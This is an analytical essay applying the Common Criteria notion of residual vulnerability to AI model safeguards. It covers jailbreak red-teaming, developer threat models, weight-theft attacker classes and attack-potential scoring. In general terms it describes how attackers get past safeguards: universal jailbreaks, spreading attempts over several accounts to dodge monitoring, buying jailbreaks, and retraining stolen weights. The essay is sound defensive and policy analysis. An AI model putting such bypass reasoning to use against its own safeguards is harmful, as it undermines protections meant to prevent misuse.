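# Residual vulnerabilities in AI safeguards: weaknesses that only stronger attackers than anticipated can exploit

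## What a residual vulnerability is

A residual vulnerability is a known weakness in a safeguard that only attackers stronger than its designers planned for could exploit. The term comes from Common Criteria (2022), the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating the security of IT products such as operating systems, chips and network devices. AI developers face the same problem of how to classify a weakness whenever they release a model whose safeguards attackers can bypass only with great effort or expense.

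Suppose a company builds a model that should refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon. Before releasing it, the company hires specialists to try to defeat that refusal, a practice called red-teaming. After three weeks of full-time work, they find a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to give the forbidden answers. Whether the safeguard has failed depends on which attacker it was meant to stop. It arguably has not failed if it was meant to stop a lone amateur with a few free evenings, since no such person would have got that far, but it has failed if it was meant to stop a well-funded group that can hire the same specialists. A company that decides which attacker it meant only after seeing the test result can therefore reach whichever verdict it likes.

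### The Common Criteria definition

Under Common Criteria, the developer writes a document called the Security Target before the evaluation. It lists the product's security functions, the assumptions about how customers will run the product, and the level of assurance the evaluation should provide. An evaluator then looks for weaknesses and sorts them.

The broadest category in Common Criteria is "vulnerability", a weakness that someone could use to violate the product's security requirements "in some environment". A potential vulnerability is a "suspected, but not confirmed, weakness", with the suspicion based on a postulated path of attack. An exploitable vulnerability lets someone violate the requirements in the operational environment, meaning the conditions in which the product is used. A residual vulnerability is a "weakness that cannot be exploited in the operational environment" but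 that would let "an attacker with greater attack potential than is anticipated" in that environment violate the requirements. Attack potential is the standard's measure of the effort an attack needs.

In the standard, the environment is everything outside the product's boundary, including the people who attack it. "Cannot be exploited" therefore means that no attacker of the expected strength can exploit the weakness under the expected conditions. A stronger attacker still could, so the definition does not contradict itself when it says that an attacker can use the weakness.

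The wording of this definition seems stable. The fifth edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) replaced the 2022 edition and revised some of the terminology, but its earlier draft (ISO/IEC, 2024) kept the definition word for word.

A residual vulnerability is a real weakness that would violate a stated security requirement, but that can be exploited only by an attacker stronger than the one anticipated in the stated conditions of use.

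Evaluators do not always confirm by experiment that a residual vulnerability is real. Under *Scheme Note 22* (2022), an instruction from CSEC, the Swedish certification body for IT security, evaluators are not expected to test potential vulnerabilities that lie beyond the relevant level of attack. They classify these as residual on judgement. IPA, Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, likewise explains in its guide for developers and evaluators that a penetration test is unnecessary where the effort an attack would need obviously exceeds the threshold. So in conventional products, the label may rest on an estimate of difficulty rather than a demonstrated attack. In AI models, a bypass usually comes to light because somebody made it work, so its existence is not in doubt and the argument is about how hard it was.

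A serious defect can still fall outside the evaluation if it violates no stated requirement. IPA gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker put a product out of service. This flaw does not count as a vulnerability if it would not compromise any function in the Security Target.

To illustrate attacker strength, IPA describes a case close to the one above, in which an expert modifies an attack tool from the internet and succeeds within two weeks. This attack scores 12 points on the Common Criteria scale. A product at any of the three lowest assurance levels only has to withstand attacks of up to 9 points, so it passes despite the weakness, which is therefore residual. At the fourth level, the product has to withstand attacks of up to 13 points, so the same weakness makes it fail.

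Conditions of use can also change how a weakness is classified. If the Security Target assumes an operational measure that blocks the attack, such as a locked server room, the evaluator does not consider the weakness further. That verdict does not apply to a customer who leaves the room unlocked.

### Neighbouring ideas

A residual vulnerability is different from residual risk, which is the expected harm that remains after all protective measures are in place. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, and risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact. A weakness that only a state laboratory could exploit may be residual and still carry a large risk if some state wants what the model can provide, while one that any amateur can exploit carries little risk if it yields only what is in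 a school textbook. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes periodic risk reports that assess residual risk by considering its models' properties together with its security controls and deployment safeguards. A list of residual vulnerabilities would be only one input to such an assessment.

An undiscovered flaw is not a residual vulnerability either, because nobody can estimate how much effort it would take to exploit. CSEC remarks that evaluators will typically not recognise weaknesses that require very high attack potential. With AI models, an intermediate case is a flaw that an outsider knows about but the developer does not. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that some people who discover a new jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) keep it secret so that the company cannot fix it before they have used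 it. Such a flaw may be fully exploitable without being on anyone's list of vulnerabilities. A developer that honestly reports no known exploitable vulnerabilities therefore cannot claim on that basis that there are none.

Finally, a residual vulnerability is different from behaviour that the safeguard was never meant to block. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that testers took about five hours to bypass one model's safeguards on a narrow category of biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker explains that companies have invested heavily in protecting a small subset of requests, so a model can look robust in its system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards) while people post its toxic output online within days. If the developer's stated requirement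 covers only biological misuse, the ten-minute bypass does not violate it, and is neither a residual nor an exploitable vulnerability.

A developer could abuse this by shortening its list of requirements until every embarrassing failure fell outside it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on reporting flaws, found seven vendors that exclude some reports on the grounds that the supposed attack is only expected model behaviour. The travel company Skyscanner, for example, described some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Some of these exclusions are surely reasonable. Common Criteria does not prevent this kind of abuse, but it warns buyers that an evaluation is meaningful only for the properties evaluated, and the Security Target shows them which those were. Unless a developer publishes something equivalent, outsiders cannot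 tell whether a weakness breaks one of its requirements or was excluded from them.

### The safeguards of an AI model

A safeguard is any measure that stops people from misusing an AI model. The most basic is refusal training. People can get a model that has only learned patterns in internet text to explain how to make dangerous substances, so, as The Star describes, companies use reinforcement learning to train it to decline certain requests. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across a user's activity and can lead to suspension. Access controls restrict who may use a model or its more dangerous abilities.

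Developers must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. This is one reason the stated conditions of use matter so much for AI. A weakness that is residual when the model runs only on the developer's own service may be trivial to exploit in a copy that anyone can download and alter.

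Defence in depth means combining several safeguards so that a request that slips past one still has to pass the next. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that Anthropic guarded its Opus 4 model and OpenAI its GPT-5 models with layered safeguards, and that other developers had pledged to do the same. They also call the security of such pipelines unclear, because few researchers had attacked them. The benefit depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If two layers each miss one harmful request in twenty and their failures are independent, both will miss the same request only once in four hundred. But the second layer adds no protection if it misses every harmful request that the first one misses.

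Layering also affects what counts as a failure. If a technique defeats refusal training but the classifier blocks it, the technique has exposed a weakness in one component without violating a requirement on the whole system. Common Criteria cautions against presenting the evaluation of one part of a product as an evaluation of the entire product. Similarly, a test of the bare model provides little evidence of how secure or vulnerable the service built around it is.

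### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ greatly in how many kinds of harmful request they unblock. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of them, so an attacker who has it can ask question after question without starting again. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. An attacker who spends three weeks developing a universal jailbreak can then get help with an entire project, whereas one who relies on narrow jailbreaks may have to repeat the effort at each step.

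AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that narrow jailbreaks are still dangerous when they open a high-risk domain, and points to an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks that led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. Universal jailbreaks are not always hard to find, either. The same article cites research that found tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly known techniques. Vulnerabilities found this easily are hard to call residual, because any attacker worth planning against could exploit them.

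### How model safeguards differ from ordinary software

Common Criteria was developed around products in which repeating an attack under the same conditions mostly gives the same result. With model safeguards, the same attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on another. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, a related attack in which instructions hidden in a document or web page hijack a model. The safeguards on an earlier generation of models stopped 96 per cent of attempts when the model was using tools, and 99.4 per cent with additional protections.

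Whether 99.4 per cent is good depends on how often the attacker can try. If every attempt had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once within 116 attempts; at 4 per cent, within 17. Real attempts are not independent. A test average mixes attacks that never work with others that nearly always do, and account monitoring may cut an attacker off long before the hundredth attempt. Even so, a low failure rate is not enough to classify a weakness as residual without specifying how many attempts the anticipated attacker gets. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), an industry effort to standardise such tests, accordingly treats robustness as a matter of degree, using paired evaluations to measure a "Resilience Gap".

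Fixing a jailbreak also differs from fixing a bug in conventional software. A software bug often sits in identifiable lines of code, and correcting them removes it for everyone who installs the update. A developer who trains a model or a classifier to recognise one jailbreak cannot be sure that it will also recognise variants, and researchers have increasingly automated the search for new attacks. Anthropic reports that it patched several specific weaknesses found by US and British government testers. When the testers produced a sophisticated universal jailbreak, Anthropic concluded that patching that one exploit would not be enough and redesigned its safeguards.

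According to CybersecAsia, Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has argued formally that no finite system of safeguards can guarantee complete protection against attackers who adapt. If he is right, every safeguard is vulnerable to some attack, but we can't infer from this how strong an attacker must be to carry it out, and that strength is what separates a residual vulnerability from an exploitable one. If anything, his argument makes the classification more useful, because there would always be vulnerabilities to classify.

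### What AI developers say instead

No document found so far from an AI developer or a government AI institute uses "residual vulnerability" in the Common Criteria sense. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) aims to measure how much "residual vulnerability remains" in the two models, but it uses the phrase for any attacks that still succeed after safety training, without reference to an anticipated attacker.

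General definitions of vulnerability do not supply the missing threshold. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws, reproduces several from NIST, including a weakness that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". These definitions do not specify how strong the source must be, so the three-week bypass is a vulnerability under them.

Developers and institutes distinguish between strong safeguards and safeguards without vulnerabilities. In its *AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic argues that its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse meet the standard it had set itself, but it expects new vulnerabilities to emerge. Similarly, a product can meet its Common Criteria requirements and still have weaknesses. In a later proposal for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic distinguishes those that unblock minor undesirable behaviour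 from those that unblock a wide range of harmful outputs, and acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing their severity. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best-protected models require "longer, more sophisticated attacks" for certain kinds of malicious request, but that "vulnerabilities remain".

News coverage of the findings can leave out much of this. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. That would be equally true of a model that can be bypassed in ten minutes and of one that takes a team of specialists three weeks.

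## How developers decide which attackers to defend against

In Common Criteria, a product's assurance level sets how strong an attacker it must withstand, and buyers can look this up. AI developers have no such shared scale. Each developer writes its own threat model, a set of assumptions about who will attack a safeguard, with what skill and resources, and for what purpose. The anticipated attacker is the strongest one the safeguard must resist under those assumptions. Because threat models differ, a bypass that takes three weeks may be residual at one company and exploitable at another.

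### The inputs of a threat model

In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreak research pays too little attention to what real attackers might do. They list questions for judging whether a threat model is realistic, such as what the attackers want, how many there are, and whether they can keep querying the model. Developers have to answer much the same questions when they decide which attackers to defend against.

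Developers first consider the attacker's goal, because it determines how much help the attacker needs, which may range from a single fact to advice at every stage of building a weapon. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so the company worries most about universal jailbreaks.

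Domain skill is what the attacker already knows about the harmful task, and it is separate from skill at bypassing models. A virologist may never have tried a jailbreak, while someone good at jailbreaking may be unable to tell a correct laboratory protocol from plausible nonsense. Tests can hide the difficulty of judging answers. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran, testers received graded feedback on their answers, which a real attacker without domain knowledge would not have.

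Time matters because most bypasses take trial and error. Money can replace time and skill, since an attacker who cannot develop a jailbreak may be able to buy one. In May 2025, Anthropic was offering outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and it calculated that the top reward equaled $520 an hour for 50 hours of work. By February 2026, it had raised the maximum to $45,000. These rewards work best against buyers who cannot outbid Anthropic, which planned to watch for evidence that jailbreaks were worth more than its rewards.

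The number of accounts limits how often the attacker can fail. Wang and colleagues argue that realistic attacks on a hosted model should assume limited queries, because the developer can ban users and patch the model. Knowledge of the defence also matters, because an attacker who knows what a classifier looks for can concentrate on what it misses. Assuming that attackers lack this knowledge is risky, as one leak can give it to all of them.

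Attackers' access ranges from an ordinary subscription to possession of the weights. Wang and colleagues note that someone with the weights can usually retrain the model a little, which is generally enough to break its safeguards. In one intermediate case, Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its classifiers, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. Anthropic therefore has to assume in its threat model either that these users are honest and nobody steals their credentials, or that something other than the classifiers would stop any misuse.

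The last input is help from other AI systems. An attacker could use a second model to write attempts, sort through the answers or run much of an operation. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes AI's role in cyber operations shifting "from assistant to orchestrator". If other models can supply the skill that attackers lack, a developer's assumption that attackers are unskilled can become outdated even if the attackers themselves learn nothing new.

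One assumption about the attacker can determine whether a weakness is residual or exploitable. Suppose a developer knows of a universal jailbreak that takes about 40 failed attempts to get working. The developer's monitoring suspends an account after ten failures, so an attacker would use up four accounts and succeed on a fifth. The threat model describes a biology graduate with three months, $2,000 and one account, which makes the weakness residual. It becomes exploitable if the developer accepts that the same graduate could open five accounts, even though the model, the classifier and the technique are unchanged.

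Giving the graduate six months instead of three would make no difference, because the graduate would run out of accounts first. A larger budget would matter only if it bought more accounts or a finished jailbreak. Developers therefore most need to justify their assumption about the limit that stops the attack, which here is the number of accounts. If that assumption is weak, generous assumptions about the attacker's other resources can't make up for it.

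### Anthropic's anticipated attackers

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) identifies the people of concern as individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want significant help obtaining and using weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The protections included classifiers, which initially covered only biological weapons.

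Anthropic considered seven ways such a person might get help. It thought the most likely was a universal jailbreak that anyone could find by searching the internet. It judged the others unlikely, including discovering a jailbreak alone, buying a secret one, misusing a trusted user's exemption and stealing the weights. It reasoned that someone working alone would have to find a jailbreak well before all the bounty hunters and hobbyists who are also looking, since Anthropic would respond once it learned of the technique.

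Anthropic provides less protection against attackers who need only a little guidance and those whose approach to making a weapon differs from the ones it focused on, because it judged these threats less likely after consulting outside specialists. It acknowledges that one could read its standard more strictly, as requiring protection against every path to harm or safeguards that never fail, but it rejected that reading because the costs would be disproportionate to the benefits.

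Anthropic's confidence in its safeguards depends heavily on the assumption that attackers need sustained guidance. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. This would seriously hinder an attacker who needs steady advice for two months, but one who could get a complete plan in one sitting might only have to wait a week or two. Anthropic recognises this possibility, and adds that most jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept the assumption and said that it would have less confidence in its safeguards if short interactions turned out to be enough.

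Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry protect against individual users and relatively small teams. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it.

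For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic considers a much stronger attacker, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. It recommends that developers make even such attackers unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably. But its own plan is to apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most concerning threats. Anthropic designed ASL-3 around people with undergraduate degrees. A bypass that only the better-funded programme could carry out would therefore count as exploitable under Anthropic's recommendation to the industry, but might count as residual under its own plan.

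The recommendations for models that can automate AI research extend to malicious employees, even the chief executive, and to users backed by the most capable states. Anthropic plans ambitious security research and extensive logging of its own AI development, but says it cannot guarantee safety at that level by itself.

Anthropic attributes the gap to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build strong safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still promises that if it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety case. The collective action argument explains why a company might release a model that some attackers can misuse, but it has no bearing on how strong those attackers are or how hard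 a weakness is to exploit, even if a competitor's model has the same weakness.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) also distinguishes attackers by skill. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives meaningful help in creating known threats to novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) puts more emphasis on resources, and its corresponding threshold concerns help to actors with low to medium resources. Both companies revise these documents, so later editions may set different thresholds.

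Thresholds like these exclude attackers only by implication. Experts fall outside OpenAI's "High" threshold presumably because they already know much of what such a model could tell them. But a threshold describes who would benefit from a model, not necessarily who might attack its safeguards. A novice at biology can be an expert at jailbreaks, or know someone who is. A developer that bases its anticipated attacker on its capability threshold therefore needs to specify separately how skilled that attacker is at bypassing safeguards.

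### Who might steal the weights

When discussing theft of model weights, developers are most explicit about which attackers they don't defend against. They usually refer to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, which sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity".

| Class | Attackers | Approximate scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
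| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

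RAND pairs these classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 should stop most attacks of the third class, but could still lose its model weights to an attack of the fourth class. Google DeepMind uses the same levels in its framework, and recommends roughly SL2 for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons and roughly SL4 for those that could automate AI research.

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's policy lists the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard is meant to defend against. They include hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some employees, and state programmes that attack broadly without singling out a target. The policy excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop novel attacks. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's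 public announcement, describes the standard as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", but this is true only if the description leaves out the most sophisticated of them, which the policy excludes.

Anthropic classifies insiders by their access to the systems that process the weights, not by skill. An employee is a "basic" insider risk if they have no access to these systems, and a "sophisticated" one if they have permanent access or can request it temporarily. ASL-3 covers basic insiders but excludes sophisticated ones, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND puts insiders in its third class, alongside the crime syndicates that ASL-3 does cover. Anthropic does have controls that make theft by sophisticated insiders harder, such as requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, but it does not claim that they are enough.

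Anthropic excluded the strongest outsiders because it believed the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, and it expected further testing to confirm this. A state with its own weapons laboratories may gain little from a model that helps undergraduates, but a thief can also pass the weights on. Anthropic thought it unlikely that someone would steal the weights and make an unprotected model widely available, partly because the thief would have to do this without the company noticing and shutting the model down. This argument is reasonable for a public website but weaker for copies shared privately, though private sharing also reaches fewer people.

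Anthropic argues that the relevant threat requires many people to have access to an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft by an insider. It adds that few employees could steal the weights. The comparison may well be right, and it supports spending more effort on jailbreaks than on insiders, but having few potential thieves does not limit the damage that one of them could do.

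By February 2026, Anthropic was saying that its security made model weight theft difficult for most attackers, "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". This wording no longer separates states that target the company from those that attack indiscriminately. It may only be a shorter summary of the same position, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic still aims to defend against untargeted state attacks.

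Under the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), signatories define a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their security should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers the developer expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The chapter also calls for safeguards that remain robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

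The code does not specify a budget, skill level or number of hours for any of these attackers. A signatory cannot ignore insiders, but it has to decide how capable an insider to plan for. It is unclear whether planning only for employees without access to the weights would satisfy the code.

### The case for a bounded threat model

Developers have to choose which attackers to defend against, because no known safeguard resists all of them. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it suspects that no provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It therefore tried to ensure that any jailbreak of Fable 5 would be either narrow or very expensive to produce, and relied on monitoring to catch successful attacks.

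Trying to stop stronger attackers also causes problems for everyone else. Anthropic reports that many users complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad, and that storing customer data for 30 days to support its monitoring hurt its relations with customers. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent. But the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent on a set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic thought that more harmless training examples could probably reduce these errors.

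Limits also serve a scientific purpose, because they let researchers compare defences under the same conditions. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) compares language models with the image classifiers that researchers studied earlier. In a typical image experiment, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3 per cent. Even with this shared limit, the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Attackers on language models can usually enter any text, so researchers have much more trouble defining what a defence must withstand. Requiring it to withstand all text is not enough, because a model that refused every request would meet that requirement but be useless.

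However, a limit that makes attacks measurable may not apply to real attackers. Wang and colleagues point out that real attackers are not usually restricted to tiny pixel changes. A developer could make the same mistake by assuming that an attacker sends only a single message, which is easier to test, when a real attacker would hold a long conversation.

These arguments justify having some limit on which attackers to defend against, but they don't establish where that limit should be. A developer that plans only for a lone amateur could use all of them just as well as one that plans for a team with a million-dollar budget.

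### When the developer chooses its own attacker

The main objection to letting developers choose which attackers to defend against is that they can excuse known weaknesses. A developer that learns of a bypass that requires substantial resources can call it residual by assuming a weaker attacker, which is much easier than strengthening the safeguard. The developer also has a commercial interest in releasing the model, and often decides for itself whether its safeguards meet the standard it wrote.

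A change in which attackers a developer defends against can look minor. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard. That month, when it first applied ASL-3, it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) describes this on its policy page as a minor revision that amended a footnote, but it removed a group of potential thieves from the standard's scope without making theft harder. Anthropic published a reason for the change, and the timing does not show that the company was trying to weaken the standard.

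The developer often has the best information about how people misuse its models, and no established outside body is ready to choose which attackers to defend against instead. An outsider could also choose badly. A regulator that required every chatbot to resist a state intelligence service would in effect ban chatbots. It is therefore more useful to ask whether outsiders can check the developer's choice than whether they should make it.

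They can do so only if the developer commits to it before seeing the test results. Anthropic publishes dated versions of its policy with a list of changes, so outsiders can see that it revised its position on insiders. It keeps its detailed threat models internal because, it says, publishing specifics could inadvertently make attempted misuse more likely.

That is a good reason to withhold the steps for making a weapon, but a weaker one for withholding the attacker's assumed hours and budget, which RAND published for five classes of attacker. Without numbers, terms such as "basic technical background" and "relatively small teams" are so vague that two honest evaluators could disagree about whether they cover a graduate who spends 60 hours and $5,000. Some numbers are sensitive. For example, if a developer published its limit on accounts, attackers would know how many to open. The developer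 could instead show such numbers to an independent reviewer in confidence.

An exclusion is also easier to check if the reason for it could turn out to be false. Anthropic's claim that its model would not help the strongest attackers could be proved wrong, as could its forecast that public universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five. Anthropic defined "publicly known" as readily found by searching the internet, so outside researchers could in principle count the days, though they would probably need the company's permission to test what they found. In 2025, Anthropic described offline monitoring, in which classifiers review conversations without needing to respond in real time, as a possible way to measure how often people discover jailbreaks. By February 2026, it had given this less priority because it had not found the results useful enough to act on.

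Developers can also check their threat models against evidence about real attackers. Anthropic reports that the people it caught using Claude in cyber operations over six months included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals. This would be strong evidence against a threat model for cyber misuse that left out states. It does not refute a decision to leave states out of a threat model for stolen weights, because these groups were misusing the service. Such evidence is always incomplete, because developers are least likely to catch the most capable attackers.

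Finally, someone independent has to be able to read a developer's reasoning about which attackers to defend against. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes Anthropic's periodic risk reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Under Anthropic's external review procedure, outside experts with no financial interest in the company read a nearly complete version of a risk report and comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions. Anthropic requires this only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. The trust that helps to oversee the company can request a review in other cases, though that review may be private. Otherwise, Anthropic can release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and no outsider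 has to examine which attackers the company assumed.

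## How the effort of an attack is scored

A threat model describes attackers in months, qualifications, dollars and accounts, which have no common unit. To judge whether a bypass is beyond the anticipated attacker, an evaluator needs to put the bypass and the attacker on one scale. Common Criteria evaluators score an attack on five factors, add up the points and compare the total, called the attack potential, with the level that the product must resist. The points come from an annex to Common Criteria's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022).

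### The five factors

Elapsed time is the time needed to identify a possible weakness, develop an attack and carry it out. Expertise is general skill with the type of product and with methods of attack, while knowledge of the product is information about its particular design. Window of opportunity is how much access an attack needs, measured in time or in copies of the product, and it reflects the risk of detection. Equipment includes software as well as hardware.

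| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a fortnight 2; a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none (attack not possible) |
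| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also understands its underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only if separate steps need experts in quite different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Information is restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical if only a few individuals know it.

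Access is easy if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten copies of the product, and moderate if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred copies. "None" means the opportunity is too short for the attack to work, for example because the attack takes two weeks and the owner changes the key every week. Evaluators can choose a value between two levels when an attack falls near a boundary.

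The table has no row for motivation, although Common Criteria treats it as part of attack potential. A highly motivated attacker will probably acquire more skill and better equipment, which the other rows already cover.

### From points to a verdict

The total score places the attack in one of five bands. A weakness is residual if the lowest-scoring successful attack on it falls in a higher band than the product must resist.

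| Total | Attack potential needed | The weakness is residual if the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | (never residual) |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic or below |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate or below |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Any of the four levels |

The 12-point attack mentioned earlier, in which an expert modifies a tool from the internet, comes from IPA's guide to the older version 3.1 of the standard, but the point values have not changed since. The two weeks score 2, the expertise 6, and the modified tool 4 because it counts as specialised equipment. The attacker needs only public information and has unlimited access, and both score 0. The total falls in the Enhanced-Basic band, so the weakness is residual against Basic attackers and exploitable by Enhanced-Basic ones.

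In another of IPA's examples, an experienced person downloads a tool that already works and succeeds within a day. This attack scores 3 points for proficiency and 0 for every other factor, so the product fails at every level. The 9-point difference between the two examples comes entirely from whether somebody has published a finished tool.

Attackers may be able to exploit one weakness in several ways. IPA points out that a layman could guess a password slowly by hand, while a proficient person could do it quickly with many computers. Evaluators have to score every scenario, and the product fails if even one attack within the required level succeeds. A developer therefore can't get a weakness classified as residual by scoring only the attack that takes the most effort.

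Developers can use the same tables before the evaluation to decide how strong a product should be. They score each attack that must not succeed, take the highest total, and require the product to resist attacks up to at least the band that total falls in.

### A hypothetical jailbreak

In this invented example, a jailbreak takes between two weeks and a month to develop (4 points) and needs an expert (6) who relies on restricted information about the safeguards (3) and specialised tools (4). The developer bans accounts along the way, so the attacker uses up about 50, which counts as moderate access (4). The total is 21, in the High band.

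The jailbreak is therefore residual if the model's safeguards only have to resist Moderate attackers, and exploitable if they have to resist High ones. An example in Common Criteria has the same total: a developer claims resistance to High attackers, but a 21-point attack succeeds. The product fails because it has shown resistance only to Moderate attackers.

Lowering any one of the jailbreak's five scores by a single level would change the verdict, because the total would fall to between 17 and 19, which is in the Moderate band. An evaluator who rated the attacker proficient rather than expert, or who found the restricted information on a public forum, would get 18 and call the weakness exploitable in a model that must resist Moderate attackers.

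### Finding an attack and repeating it

In the general method, evaluators give one score to the whole attack, from the initial idea to success. In a variant for smartcards, they separately score the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it on another card, then add the two scores. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, calls these phases identification and exploitation. It assumes that one attacker finds the attack and writes step-by-step instructions, which a different attacker follows.

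This matters for jailbreaks because one may take a specialist weeks to find but take anyone only a few minutes to use. The table below applies the smartcard points to the hypothetical jailbreak, again only as an illustration. It compares a jailbreak that needs the same work for every use with one that a layman can use within an hour by following instructions.

| Factor | Finding it | Repeating it with the same work | Repeating it from instructions |
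|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Expertise | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Access (accounts) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Subtotal | 15 | 18 | 2 |
| Total including finding it | | 33 | 17 |

Knowledge scores zero for repeating either jailbreak, because the instructions supply it. The smartcard scale has different bands, which describe the attackers that a product resists. A product whose lowest-scoring successful attack scores 31 or more resists High attackers, and one with a score of 16 to 20 resists only Basic attackers. Although both jailbreaks score 21 under the general method, the one that is hard to repeat would leave the product with the top smartcard rating, and the one that is easy to repeat would leave it with the lowest.

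Under an ENISA rule for smartcards, the exploitation phase scores no points if the attacker extracts a secret master key that every card shares, because the attack instructions already contain the key. A universal jailbreak resembles such a key, since one discovery can help many people with many requests. However, a developer can try to block a jailbreak on its servers within days, whereas ENISA suggests three to five years as a worst-case time for replacing a generation of cards.

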